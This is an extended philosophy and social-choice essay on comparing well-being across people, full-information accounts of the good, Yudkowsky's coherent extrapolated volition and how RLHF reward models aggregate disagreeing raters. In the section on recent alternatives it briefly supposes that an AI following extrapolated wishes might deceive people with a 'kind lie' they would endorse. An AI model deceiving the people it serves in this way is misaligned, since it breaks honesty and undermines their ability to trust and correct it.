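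1. Ann with concerts is better off than Ann without, because she prefers it.
2. Ann without concerts is better off than Ben with them, because everyone agrees.
3. Ben with concerts is better off than Ben without, because he prefers it.
4. Ben without concerts is better off than Ann with them, because everyone agrees.

Each person's own ranking can still be consistent. Ann must think that Ben would be better off without concerts, and Ben must think the same about her. The principle of acceptance rules this out by requiring everyone to agree with each person about that person's own life, so a theory based on extended preferences needs the principle.

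Greaves and Lederman argue that informed and rational people can violate Harsanyi's principle of acceptance. Olga, an academic, thinks little of a banker's values. If she had to have those values, she might still want to be an academic, even though this would frustrate her banker's preferences. Neil, a banker with the same values, wants to be a banker. Harsanyi defended acceptance by arguing that a person's own preferences, not other people's ideas about what is good for her, determine her interests. But Olga can respect Neil's right to run his life by his own preferences and still have a different preference about what she would do in his place.

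We could try to save the principle by also requiring that rational people never go against the facts about who is better off. A rational person will then accept what Neil wants for himself. But if one life is at least as good as another, every rational person must rank it at least as high. So whenever two rational people have opposite preferences between Ann's life and Ben's, the lives are incomparable, and the trouble with unanimity returns.

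The strictest demand on rational people is that their extended preferences match the facts about well-being exactly. All rational people then agree, as Harsanyi hoped, but the explanation of well-being is circular. One life is supposed to be better than another because rational people prefer it, yet people count as rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by the fact that rational people believe it, while counting people as rational only if their beliefs about arithmetic are true. They conclude that anyone who bases well-being on preferences should base comparisons between people on something other than extended preferences, perhaps on basic facts about how strongly people want things.

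### The same problem one level up

In 1968 the economist Prasanta Pattanaik accepted that impartial observers would disagree and suggested using Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to combine their rankings into a weighted sum. In the town with the park, the first observer favours concerts by 0.55 to 0.5 and the second favours quiet by 0.5 to 0.45. The two options tie if the observers count equally; otherwise, the observer who counts more gets her way. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each observer's scale should count, the same question the observer was supposed to answer for Ann and Ben. Mongin adds that unanimity may be a poor test when people make moral judgments. And if observers also have different probabilities of being each person, even a weighted sum may be impossible, as it was for the duellists who disagreed about who would win.

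The observer therefore moves the aggregation problem up a level instead of removing it. The new problem may well be easier, because an observer who might be anyone has no personal stake in the concerts, and hardly anyone would rather be an average Roman slave than Queen Victoria. But Broome and the financial adviser disagree because they value different things, not because each wants to protect his or her own position. They would still disagree if neither knew whose life they would lead.

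## Whether one mind can know what every life is like

Harsanyi's observer can compare being Ann with being Ben only if she knows what each life is like. Philosophers have mostly studied a narrower question, whether a person can know what the different lives she could lead are like well enough to compare them. They came to this question through theories about what makes a life good for the person who lives it.

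### The full-information view

Getting what we want doesn't always do us good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. We can also fail to want something good, as when someone who would love pineapple has never tasted it. According to the full-information view, what is good for you is therefore what you would want for yourself if you knew what every life open to you was like. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick required the person to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Richard Brandt, Rawls, Hare and Harsanyi later defended views of this kind.

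Peter Railton's 1986 version accounts for the fact that a fully informed person has different needs. A visitor to a town may do well to ask the locals where to eat, but if she knew everything, she would not want to ask. Railton therefore imagines a fully informed version of her as her adviser. Under the definition quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), what is good for the visitor is what this adviser would want her to want in her actual circumstances.

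David Enoch asks why information should matter if a person's good depends on her desires. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time, which the watch may not show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to change the battery. Correcting desires likewise seems to assume that some things are good for us whatever we want. Sobel replies that the adviser does have something to get right, which is what the options would be like. The woman wanted the marriage as she falsely imagined it, so in a sense she never wanted the marriage she would have had. This is a good answer to Enoch, but it makes the view depend on an accurate forecast. Sobel accepts that if the adviser can't make an accurate forecast, this reason for consulting her disappears.

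### Sobel's dilemma

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach was unworkable. The adviser could either learn about the possible lives without living them or live them all, and he thought that neither would give her the knowledge she needs.

Suppose Clare, who is twenty, could either enter a convent or leave the church and become a surgeon. If she enters the convent, she will come to feel God's presence whenever she prays. If she leaves, she will come to find prayer empty and be glad she gave it up.

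Reading detailed reports of both lives may not be enough for her adviser. Sobel thought that some experiences reveal the importance of facts we already knew but to which "we had previously been dead". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes a similar point with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black and white room. She may know all the physics of colour and have read many descriptions of red, but she doesn't seem to know what seeing red is like. An adviser who has only read about prayer may likewise not know what praying is like.

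If the adviser instead lives the lives one after another and remembers them, each life changes how the next one feels. Sobel's example is a first kiss, which can't feel the same to someone who remembers many earlier kisses. Stephen Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adds that if all of a person's possible lives include 1963, President Kennedy's assassination will shock the adviser only once. An adviser who has already been the surgeon enters the convent remembering decades of finding prayer empty, so she can't pray as Clare would have. Reversing the order doesn't help, because the surgeon would then remember feeling God's presence.

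The adviser could avoid this by forgetting each life before she starts the next and recovering all the memories at the end. Each life would then feel as it should. But as a nun she would think a surgeon's life misses what matters most, and as a surgeon she would think a nun's life is wasted. When the memories return, she would have to judge both lives from some point of view, and remembering devotion is different from being devout. She may undervalue the convent if her final outlook is closer to the surgeon's, or surgery if it is closer to the nun's.

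Sobel also feared that the adviser might go mad when so many memories suddenly returned, or that she might see Clare's ordinary life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Clare would be better off dead. These worries are less serious, because they assume that the adviser has human weaknesses. Someone who would hate to lose her own abilities can still recognise that people without them enjoy their lives.

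The conflicting verdicts are harder to deal with. They would arise even without amnesia, since Clare's outlook changes as she ages, and a fully informed Clare of twenty might disagree with a fully informed Clare of fifty. Adding up the verdicts requires a common scale, so the difficulty of comparing two people's utilities also arises between two versions of Clare, such as the devout one and the unbelieving one. We could let Clare's own preference settle the disagreement, but as *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out, we would then have to decide which of her preferences to use.

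### Whether the adviser still speaks for Clare

In 1995, Connie Rosati raised two more objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. One is that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel empathy for the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the woman herself has little empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to.

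Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes a person must go through to become fully informed are improvements, so the adviser keeps her authority. Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects the requirement, arguing that something can be good for a person who is incapable of caring about it. In Campbell's plausible example, an addict who is forced to quit may be better off even if he never comes to appreciate it. But dropping the requirement gives up something Railton wanted, an account on which a person's good would not be "intolerably alienating" to her. This was a large part of the reason for starting from her desires.

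Rosati also objects that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating either one leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Rosati thinks that an adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely to suit each life that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring one to the other.

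Clare's fully informed adviser also knows whether God exists. She can't share the nun's faith if God doesn't exist, or the surgeon's disbelief if God does, without losing that knowledge. Knowing all the facts can therefore make it harder to know what a life is like from the inside. But this doesn't explain every such conflict. Campbell, adapting Rosati, considers a philanthropist who delights in relieving suffering and a sadist who delights in causing it. Neither needs to be wrong about any fact, but nobody can fully feel both delights at once.

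### Transformative experience

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that ordinary people face a similar difficulty in some of their most important decisions. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you what something is like and you could not have learned this without having it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes your core preferences or values. Paul thinks that having a first child is usually both.

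Paul starts from the idea that to choose rationally, you compare the expected utilities of your options, so you have to estimate how good each possible outcome would be for you. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like to live through it. She thinks you have to estimate this part by imagining the experience, which you can't do if you have never had one of that kind. So you can't work out whether having a child is the better option if you have never had one.

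Many philosophers think that she underestimates what people can find out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger brother or sister has some evidence about parenthood. Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can imagine parenthood by building on the experience of babysitting. Nomy Arpaly blames our failures on details that never occur to us. For example, few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. We can also learn from what other people tell us. Villiger's review *Transformative Experience* (2024) mentions a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

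These replies work well for parenthood but less well for gaining a new sense, such as sight. They also don't address personal transformation, in which an experience changes a person's preferences. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they have. Someone could predict this change perfectly and still not know whether to choose by her present preferences or by those she would have as a parent.

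The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks the answer depends on what kind of value is at stake. His post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* gives three examples. In the first, you love water parks, but the waiting list for the best one is twenty years long and you know you will have lost interest by then, so you shouldn't pay to join it. In the second, you expect to become less liberal about immigration, and you can choose now what your country's policy will be in twenty years. You should choose a liberal one, because you think your future opinion is wrong. In the third, you must decide whether to accept a dream job abroad that starts in twenty years, by which time you will care more about a friendship that the move would end. Here Pettigrew counts both present and future preferences, and gives the future ones more weight the longer you will have them.

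His proposal fits these examples, but Clare would first have to decide what sort of value faith has, and the nun and the surgeon are likely to disagree about that too. If she thinks of prayer as a source of comfort, she should consult the person who will be praying. If she thinks she owes prayer to God, she should follow her present judgment about her duty.

### Whether a rough comparison is enough

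Campbell argues that Sobel and Rosati ask for too much. Nobody can fully appreciate the tastes of chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same time, but people easily compare them. He imagines an adviser who lives each life with amnesia, remembers it accurately afterwards and can repeat any pair as often as she likes. In each comparison, the more satisfying life gets two points and the other gets none. If she can't tell which is more satisfying, each gets one point.

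The points are meant to solve a problem with near-ties. Suppose the adviser can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, which gives a consistent ranking. But if she had compared only X and Y, they would have tied. Adding Z puts X ahead, so the method violates Arrow's independence condition. Campbell could reply that Z gives the adviser evidence about X and Y, just as a third colour sample can help us see a difference between two others.

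A bigger limitation is that Campbell's adviser rates how satisfying each life feels, whereas Railton's says what she wants for the person. Campbell expects different advisers to agree because they only have to recognise the satisfaction already there in the life. But he accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone could be that of a serial killer, and that her adviser might not want it for her. His reply therefore helps someone who thinks only the quality of experience matters, but it gives Clare's adviser no way to choose between faith and surgery if both lives are about equally satisfying and each self values something besides satisfaction.

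In the debate about Paul, Antti Kauppinen argues that we should base big decisions on what is objectively valuable and fits our past efforts and commitments, and that how the outcome feels is irrelevant. Villiger disagrees, because an unknown experience could always be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else. Who is right seems to depend on what the person wants. Clare's adviser can learn a lot from the hospital's records if she mainly wants to cure people, but much less from records of convent life if she wants to be close to God.

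A person may also be able to remember more than one point of view. A convert can often explain what she used to find attractive in her old beliefs. This makes Rosati's chameleon less mysterious, since people do something similar on a small scale. Campbell also thinks that living through many perspectives would make even an insensitive adviser more understanding. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions adults who marvel that they ever believed in Santa Claus. They remember the belief but can no longer see the world as they did when they held it.

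We could also accept that some lives are incomparable. A good account of well-being may not rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't classify every head as bald or not bald. If the fully informed nun and the fully informed surgeon each prefer their own life, perhaps neither life is better for Clare.

Some recent defenders of the full-information view accept that a person can have several ideal selves who disagree, but still want a single answer. One proposal is to let the ideal selves vote, for example by the Borda rule. This would often favour moderate lives over extreme ones, but Clare might feel little reason to accept a result when the selves who voted for it had contradictory reasons. Another proposal is to let the actual Clare choose which ideal self to trust. Every ideal self already has the facts, so Clare would settle only what the facts leave open,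 even though she has the final say and is the only one who isn't fully informed.

### From one person's lives to everybody's

An observer of many people faces Sobel's dilemma too. Suppose Ann is a nun, Ben is a surgeon who finds devotion empty, and their town must decide whether to turn the convent into a hospital. The observer may not learn from reports what Ann would lose. If the observer lives Ben's life first and remembers it, she can't experience Ann's life as Ann does, and if she forgets each life in turn, she reaches two opposed verdicts. Her task may well be harder than the adviser's, because different people usually differ more than the possible versions of one person. She also can't use the proposal that lets Clare choose an ideal self, because a society has no actual self to choose one.

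The analogy is weaker in other ways, which helps the observer. Clare's adviser has to speak for Clare, so it matters if the adviser has become a stranger to her. The observer doesn't have to speak for Ann in particular, and Firth wanted an ideal observer to have no personal interests anyway. A mind like a chameleon's might suit that role, although it would still need a rule for combining what it learned. Ann and Ben also both exist and can say what they want, whereas at most one of Clare's two future selves will ever exist. If the observer accepts each person's judgment about their own life, as Harsanyi's principle of acceptance requires, she doesn't need a neutral verdict on whether devotion is worthwhile, but she still has to compare Ann's loss with Ben's gain. This is often easier than comparing whole lives, because most collective decisions change only part of a life, and she can know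 that a broken leg is usually worse than a missed bus without having lived as both Ann and Ben.

So the argument doesn't prove that such an observer is impossible. It rules out a mind that finds devotion deeply meaningful and entirely empty at the same moment, but an observer can know about both attitudes without having both at once. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that the idea of an adviser who appreciates every life leads to difficult problems, not that such an adviser couldn't exist. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that accounts based on informed desires were still the most plausible, despite the objections. An adviser who makes mistakes is a serious problem for a theory that defines a person's good by her advice, but less of a problem for someone who only wants better guidance from a person or a machine.

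The argument better supports the conclusion that the observer's verdicts would be incomplete. Both of Clare's future selves would rather do without chronic toothache, so the observer can rank each life above the same life with toothache. She can't rank the convent against surgery without deciding how much each self's view should count, and she can't settle that by learning more about the two lives. There could be many such gaps. Greaves and Lederman found that hardly any lives are comparable if every informed person can veto a comparison, and the same could happen if every informed version of Clare had a veto. One possible Clare might join a sect that welcomes toothache as a penance, and the observer would have to overrule that Clare to keep even the toothache comparison.

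## Coherent extrapolated volition: acting on what people would agree to want

An observer whose ranking has gaps can still act on the parts she is sure of. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed something similar for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, then act only where those wishes agreed.

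Yudkowsky starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

To extrapolate a person's volition, the AI would estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up alongside other people. Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be a different person with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says he decided this because Steve hurts people, but the AI can see that his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves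 the killing out of Fred's volition.

An extrapolation can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky names three quantities to track. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana once you had it but would complain if you didn't get it, much as Vera objected to whichever drink the group chose. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

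### Acting on agreement

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a simple majority because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when it is extrapolating to selves far removed from who we are now. Suppose our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake.

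He withdrew part of this scheme two days after writing it. He had meant the AI to begin by working out what people would want to run next, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. If changing the programmers' first attempt required very wide agreement, people might never escape its mistakes. He therefore suggested that an alternative that won clearly enough should be able to replace the starting rules entirely, and he kept his rules about coherence mainly as a sketch of how a good society might work afterwards.

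Yudkowsky's later account, in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the main idea. If people knew everything the AI knew, nearly all of them would want it not to turn them into paperclips, but they might still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect them from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over toppings. Yudkowsky now considers the proposal far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligent AI, and would start with one that carries out limited tasks.

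### A conflict that knowledge ends, and one that it doesn't

Suppose half the people in a town want to fell an old wood and the other half want to keep it, so a vote would be a tie. The first half want to fell it only because they believe the trees spread a disease to their cattle, but the disease actually comes from a pond. When the AI extrapolates what the townspeople would want if they knew this, the conflict is resolved, because nobody would want to fell the wood.

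Now suppose everyone knows the facts. Half want the wood to stay wild for its own sake, and half want a formal garden in its place, also for its own sake. More thought might or might not change these aims. If the garden's supporters each value it at 3 and the wood's defenders each value it at 2, on a common scale, adding up utilities favours the garden by 150 to 100. Yudkowsky's AI wouldn't choose the garden on those grounds, because the strong disagreement leaves no coherent wish to act on.

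Yudkowsky hopes that many conflicts are like the one about the cattle. People also disagree because they reason badly, or because of impulses they would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up. This is a good reason to expect some agreement, but the two halves of the town could still disagree without hating each other or making any mistake.

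### Whether holding back is neutral

If the AI stays out of the second dispute, the gardeners can cut down the wood, and its defenders can't bring it back. If it forbids cutting to keep both options open, the defenders have what they want for as long as the ban lasts. Similarly, an AI that left Chris and Dorothy alone would let Chris build his tower.

An unsigned comment on the Arbital page makes the same point about someone who is about to become dictator of the world and wants to be fair. The dictator could share all resources equally among living people or do nothing, and people could justifiably object to either. The commenter adds that many people care about the wider world as well as their own lives, and that such wishes compete for resources. The AI can leave pizza toppings alone because each person can eat a different pizza, but the townspeople have to share one wood.

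Yudkowsky suggests asking what an ordinary helpful person would do. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, you would look for one they both like. If there isn't one, you could bring a kind that one of them likes and the other can tolerate, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. This is sensible, and the townspeople might agree to a coin toss even though they can't agree about the wood. But if the gardeners would rather start felling trees than risk losing the toss, the AI has to impose a procedure on them or let them go ahead.

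People's wishes might also conflict almost everywhere. In 2004, Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything in the required sense, in which case the AI should stop safely rather than invent an answer. On Arbital he is more inclined to blame the method. If an extrapolation found no coherent wish to avoid becoming paperclips, he would suspect that the programmers had defined people's wishes badly. That seems right, but it gives the programmers a reason to keep trying methods until they like the result. Yudkowsky warns them not to make a dozen attempts, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws they couldn't see.

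### Arrow's theorem and the scaling of utilities

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, asked what the AI should do if extrapolation made people agree about the facts but not about what they want. He wanted the AI's combined ranking to respect unanimity and independence and to have no dictator. Arrow's theorem rules this out if the AI knows only the order of people's preferences. Muehlhauser thought neuroscience offered a way to avoid this result, because the brain seems to encode the strength of a preference in nerve impulses per second.

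Wei Dai replied that few people consider Arrow's theorem the main problem. Economists already use von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, and the harder problem is matching one person's scale with another's. Even if a person's brain uses a particular scale, Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to let that scale determine how much she counts. Another commenter imagined a person who alters her brain so that all her utilities are a hundred times larger. She would make the same choices but have a hundred times as much influence on the AI. Muehlhauser answered that he didn't know how to solve the scaling problem and had meant to discuss only Arrow's theorem.

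Dai was right, since strengths of preference avoid Arrow's result only if they are comparable between people. Yudkowsky's proposal leaves disputed questions open, so it may not need a complete ranking, but it does need a common scale. If it acted only on unanimous wishes, one person who wanted everybody turned into paperclips could stop the AI from protecting the rest. Yudkowsky avoids this by letting strong agreement override weak or muddled objections, which requires the AI to compare how strongly different people feel.

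### Finding what is good or defining it

Extrapolation also faces Sobel's objection that no adviser could know what all of a person's possible lives are like. In 2013, Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson replied that Sobel was objecting to a definition of what is good for a person, which has to be right in every case. They argued that Yudkowsky's procedure is meant to find out what is good for people, and only needs to be accurate enough to show what sort of AI to build next.

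They suggested simulating several versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and letting these versions vote and trade with one another. No single adviser would then have to live every life and forget each one in turn. They admitted that the members of this parliament might still think the actual person would be better off dead, as Sobel feared. None of the members would have experienced every life, either. And if most of the possible paths drove the person mad, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad.

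This reply works well for someone who thinks that a person's good depends on something other than what the person would want if idealized. It helps Yudkowsky less, because he also holds that asking what is right means asking what an idealized version of ourselves would want. An AI could still estimate the answer roughly, but only if an answer exists.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always a right answer about what a person would want if they knew more. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors but can't explain why in terms Carlsmith understands. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become alien to him. Yudkowsky's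 caution about acting on wishes far from people's current ones would favour the puppies, but it wouldn't settle whether galaxy Joe was right.

Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who is about to idealize herself must decide whether to read it. If she relies on her present views, she may be protecting a mistake, but to rely on the views she would have after idealization, she first has to know which idealization to use. Requiring her later self to approve of the process doesn't help, since someone who has been brainwashed may approve of the brainwashing too. The order of her experiences may also matter, because reading one book first can change what she makes of the next.

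Yudkowsky noticed some of this. He would have the AI first ask which of Fred's desires Fred wants it to count, and then what Fred wants it to do. Different starting points might still lead to different stable results, and he was willing to accept any of them that gave people a good world. If people's wishes failed to cohere, the AI could vary how far it extrapolated and try one other order of questions. If that failed too, it should give up.

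Carlsmith considers a similar response. His possible idealized selves may disagree about a lot, but none of the plausible ones wants to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can trust them on that. Where they disagree, he thinks there is nothing further to discover, so he must choose what sort of person to be. One person can make that choice alone, but the members of a group may choose differently, and somebody then has to combine their choices.

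Other proposals rely less on idealization. *Coherent aggregated volition* (Goertzel, 2010) would combine what people actually want into a logically consistent and compact set of goals. This avoids galaxy Joe, but it may preserve the farmers' mistake about the trees. *Humanity as an entity* suggests letting people's own values determine how to settle their conflicts and how far to extrapolate, and accepting some contradictions if people are content with them. It acknowledges that the process still needs a starting rule, and people who disagree about the wood may also disagree about that rule.

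### What a majority wants for a minority

Yudkowsky accepted that extrapolation might not make most people kind. Perhaps 80% of humanity would vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or to exclude the other 20% from future decisions. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that programmers shouldn't impose their morality on everyone else. He would allow only a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted result and can stop the AI but not steer it.

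The Arbital version gives a similar veto to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If they reject the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might protect the tortured beings, but only if the contributors care about them.

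Yudkowsky had hoped that bargaining would protect minorities. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, representatives of different views trade influence, so a small group that cares intensely about animals could concentrate its influence on protecting them. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the talks fail, and Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in this rule. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, which is worth −100 to each of the others, while any other dictator would give them a world worth 1. For the 99%, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off accepting a world worth 0, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject random dictatorship as the starting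 point for bargaining.

Cederborg concludes more broadly that an AI that does what a group wants is dangerous for the individuals in it. He proposes giving each person a meaningful say, from the start, over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern her. A fanatic who wanted to punish heretics would then have to overcome the heretics' objections. The safeguard is attractive, but as with Dworkin's test, somebody has to decide which preferences concern whom.

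In 2004, Yudkowsky gave two reasons against starting from individual wishes alone. First, people who start by deciding together can later choose to let everyone decide separately, but people who start separately cannot later change the rules by a collective decision. Second, he worried that infants' own extrapolated wishes might not include growing into ordinary adults. These objections apply less to Cederborg's proposal, because it gives each person influence over some preferences rather than complete control of her own future.

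### Recent alternatives

*Position* (2026) argues for fixed limits that even idealized wishes can't override. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive people if it concluded that they would, on reflection, endorse a kind lie. The paper would require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules whatever people would want, and otherwise leave room for different values. It defends these requirements as useful for almost any goal, much as Rawls defended basic goods that everyone has reason to want. But if people would endorse the lie, the rule against it needs some other authority, and Yudkowsky avoided a bill of rights because he doubted that programmers had the authority to impose one.

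*Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes supporting many people and organisations with different goals while AI develops, without assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. People can then try different ways of living, but they still need some way to decide about the wood.

In late 2026, writers argued more broadly about whether people should hand control to superintelligent AI at all. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to Scott Alexander's suggestion that, if we had a godlike and benevolent AI, we should just ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also opposes handing over control, but thinks the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky claimed in 2004 that his proposal never surrenders humanity's future to an outside god, because the AI would act on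 human wishes. His proposal differs from Alexander's in that respect, but the AI would follow the wishes of idealized versions of us, and we might not recognise their decisions as our own.

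## What a reward model learns from people who disagree

Yudkowsky's proposal needs an AI that can work out what people would want on reflection. Today's developers usually settle for asking people which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these judgments to train a reward model, a function that scores an AI system's answers, and then train the system to get high scores. When the people judging disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences, so we can ask which aggregation rule it follows.

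### From comparisons to a score

The standard process has four steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. A rater sees two of the answers and picks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts, and the developers pool their choices.
3. The developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
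4. They train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The third step usually relies on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answers *y* and *z* have scores *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*), the chance that a rater prefers *y* to *z* is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))</sup>).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and an answer two points ahead wins 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

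If training in the fourth step works perfectly, the chance that the language model gives an answer becomes proportional to its chance before that step multiplied by e<sup>*k* × score</sup>. The developers choose *k*, which sets how strongly the scores change the model's behaviour.

The Bradley-Terry formula suits one person who has a fixed standard and sometimes makes mistakes. When it is applied to a group, it treats everyone as having the same standard and all disagreement as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this makes raters interchangeable. Suppose seven raters out of ten always prefer a blunt answer and three always prefer a gentle one. The blunt answer scores 0.85 points higher. The gap would be the same if all ten slightly preferred the blunt answer and each picked it 70% of the time.

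### How often raters disagree

Sometimes it is reasonable to treat disagreement as noise. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025) had people look at an image and compare two AI answers about whether it was AI-generated. They could pick either answer, call a tie or reject both. Pairs of raters agreed on 68.0% of their judgments, but when both picked a winner, they picked the same one 98.3% of the time. Nearly all the disagreement was about whether one answer was clearly better.

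Unlike that task, many questions about how a chatbot should behave have no correct answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied people who labelled online posts as hateful or merely offensive. Each post had only three labels, so the study could not separate real differences about where to draw the line from careless mistakes. It suggests that reward models face the same difficulty but does not test this.

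*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected judgments from 2,296 people and found that reward models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Disagreement among the raters may explain part of this low correlation, but a reward model can also predict ratings poorly when people agree.

### Why the reward follows the Borda rule

Suppose we know exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and we can give each answer any score. The scores that best fit these shares under the Bradley-Terry formula then rank the answers in the same order as the Borda rule. Here, an answer's Borda score is its win rate against an answer drawn at random from the pool.

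The proof has two steps. First, raising one answer's score slightly while the others stay fixed worsens the fit if the scores predict a higher average win rate for that answer than it really has, and improves the fit if they predict a lower one. At the best fit, no small change helps, so every answer's predicted average win rate must equal its real one. Second, all the answers face the same pool of opponents, so an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average. An answer with a higher real average must therefore have a higher score.

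The mathematician Ernst Zermelo was already using the equality in the first step in 1929, to calculate the results of tournaments.

We can apply the theorem to the five voters from the example in which the Borda rule violates independence. Three ranked the options A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. If we treat the voters as raters and the options as answers, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

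| Pair | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

The win rates predicted from the scores are wrong for every pair, but each answer's average win rate is right, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. B therefore ranks first, although most raters prefer A to B.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with narrower but stronger support. That is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that talks to everybody, and here nobody ranks B last, while two raters rank A last. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. A developer who wanted the majority's favourite would not get it by collecting more comparisons, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

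### Near-duplicate answers

Because an answer's score depends on its opponents, it also depends on how many versions of each opponent are in the pool. Suppose the language model writes three more versions of A that differ only in wording, and raters split evenly between any two versions. Each version of A wins 54% of its comparisons with other answers, while B wins 52%, so A takes first place. Adding three rewordings of B instead would also put A first, by 60% to 58%. B had led because it beat C, and in both cases C now makes up a smaller share of B's opponents.

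Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions is little evidence of what people want. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that adding a near-duplicate can substantially change the scores that the standard method gives. They propose placing the answers on a map, with similar answers close together, and weighting each answer by the area that is nearer to it than to any other answer. Several rewordings then share the area that one of them would have had alone. If A, B and C started with equal areas, B would stay in first place however many rewordings of A the model wrote.

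Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighted method is robust to near-duplicates, provided that people value similar answers similarly. They also tested it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters. Adding near-duplicates changed the standard method's scores much more than the weighted method's.

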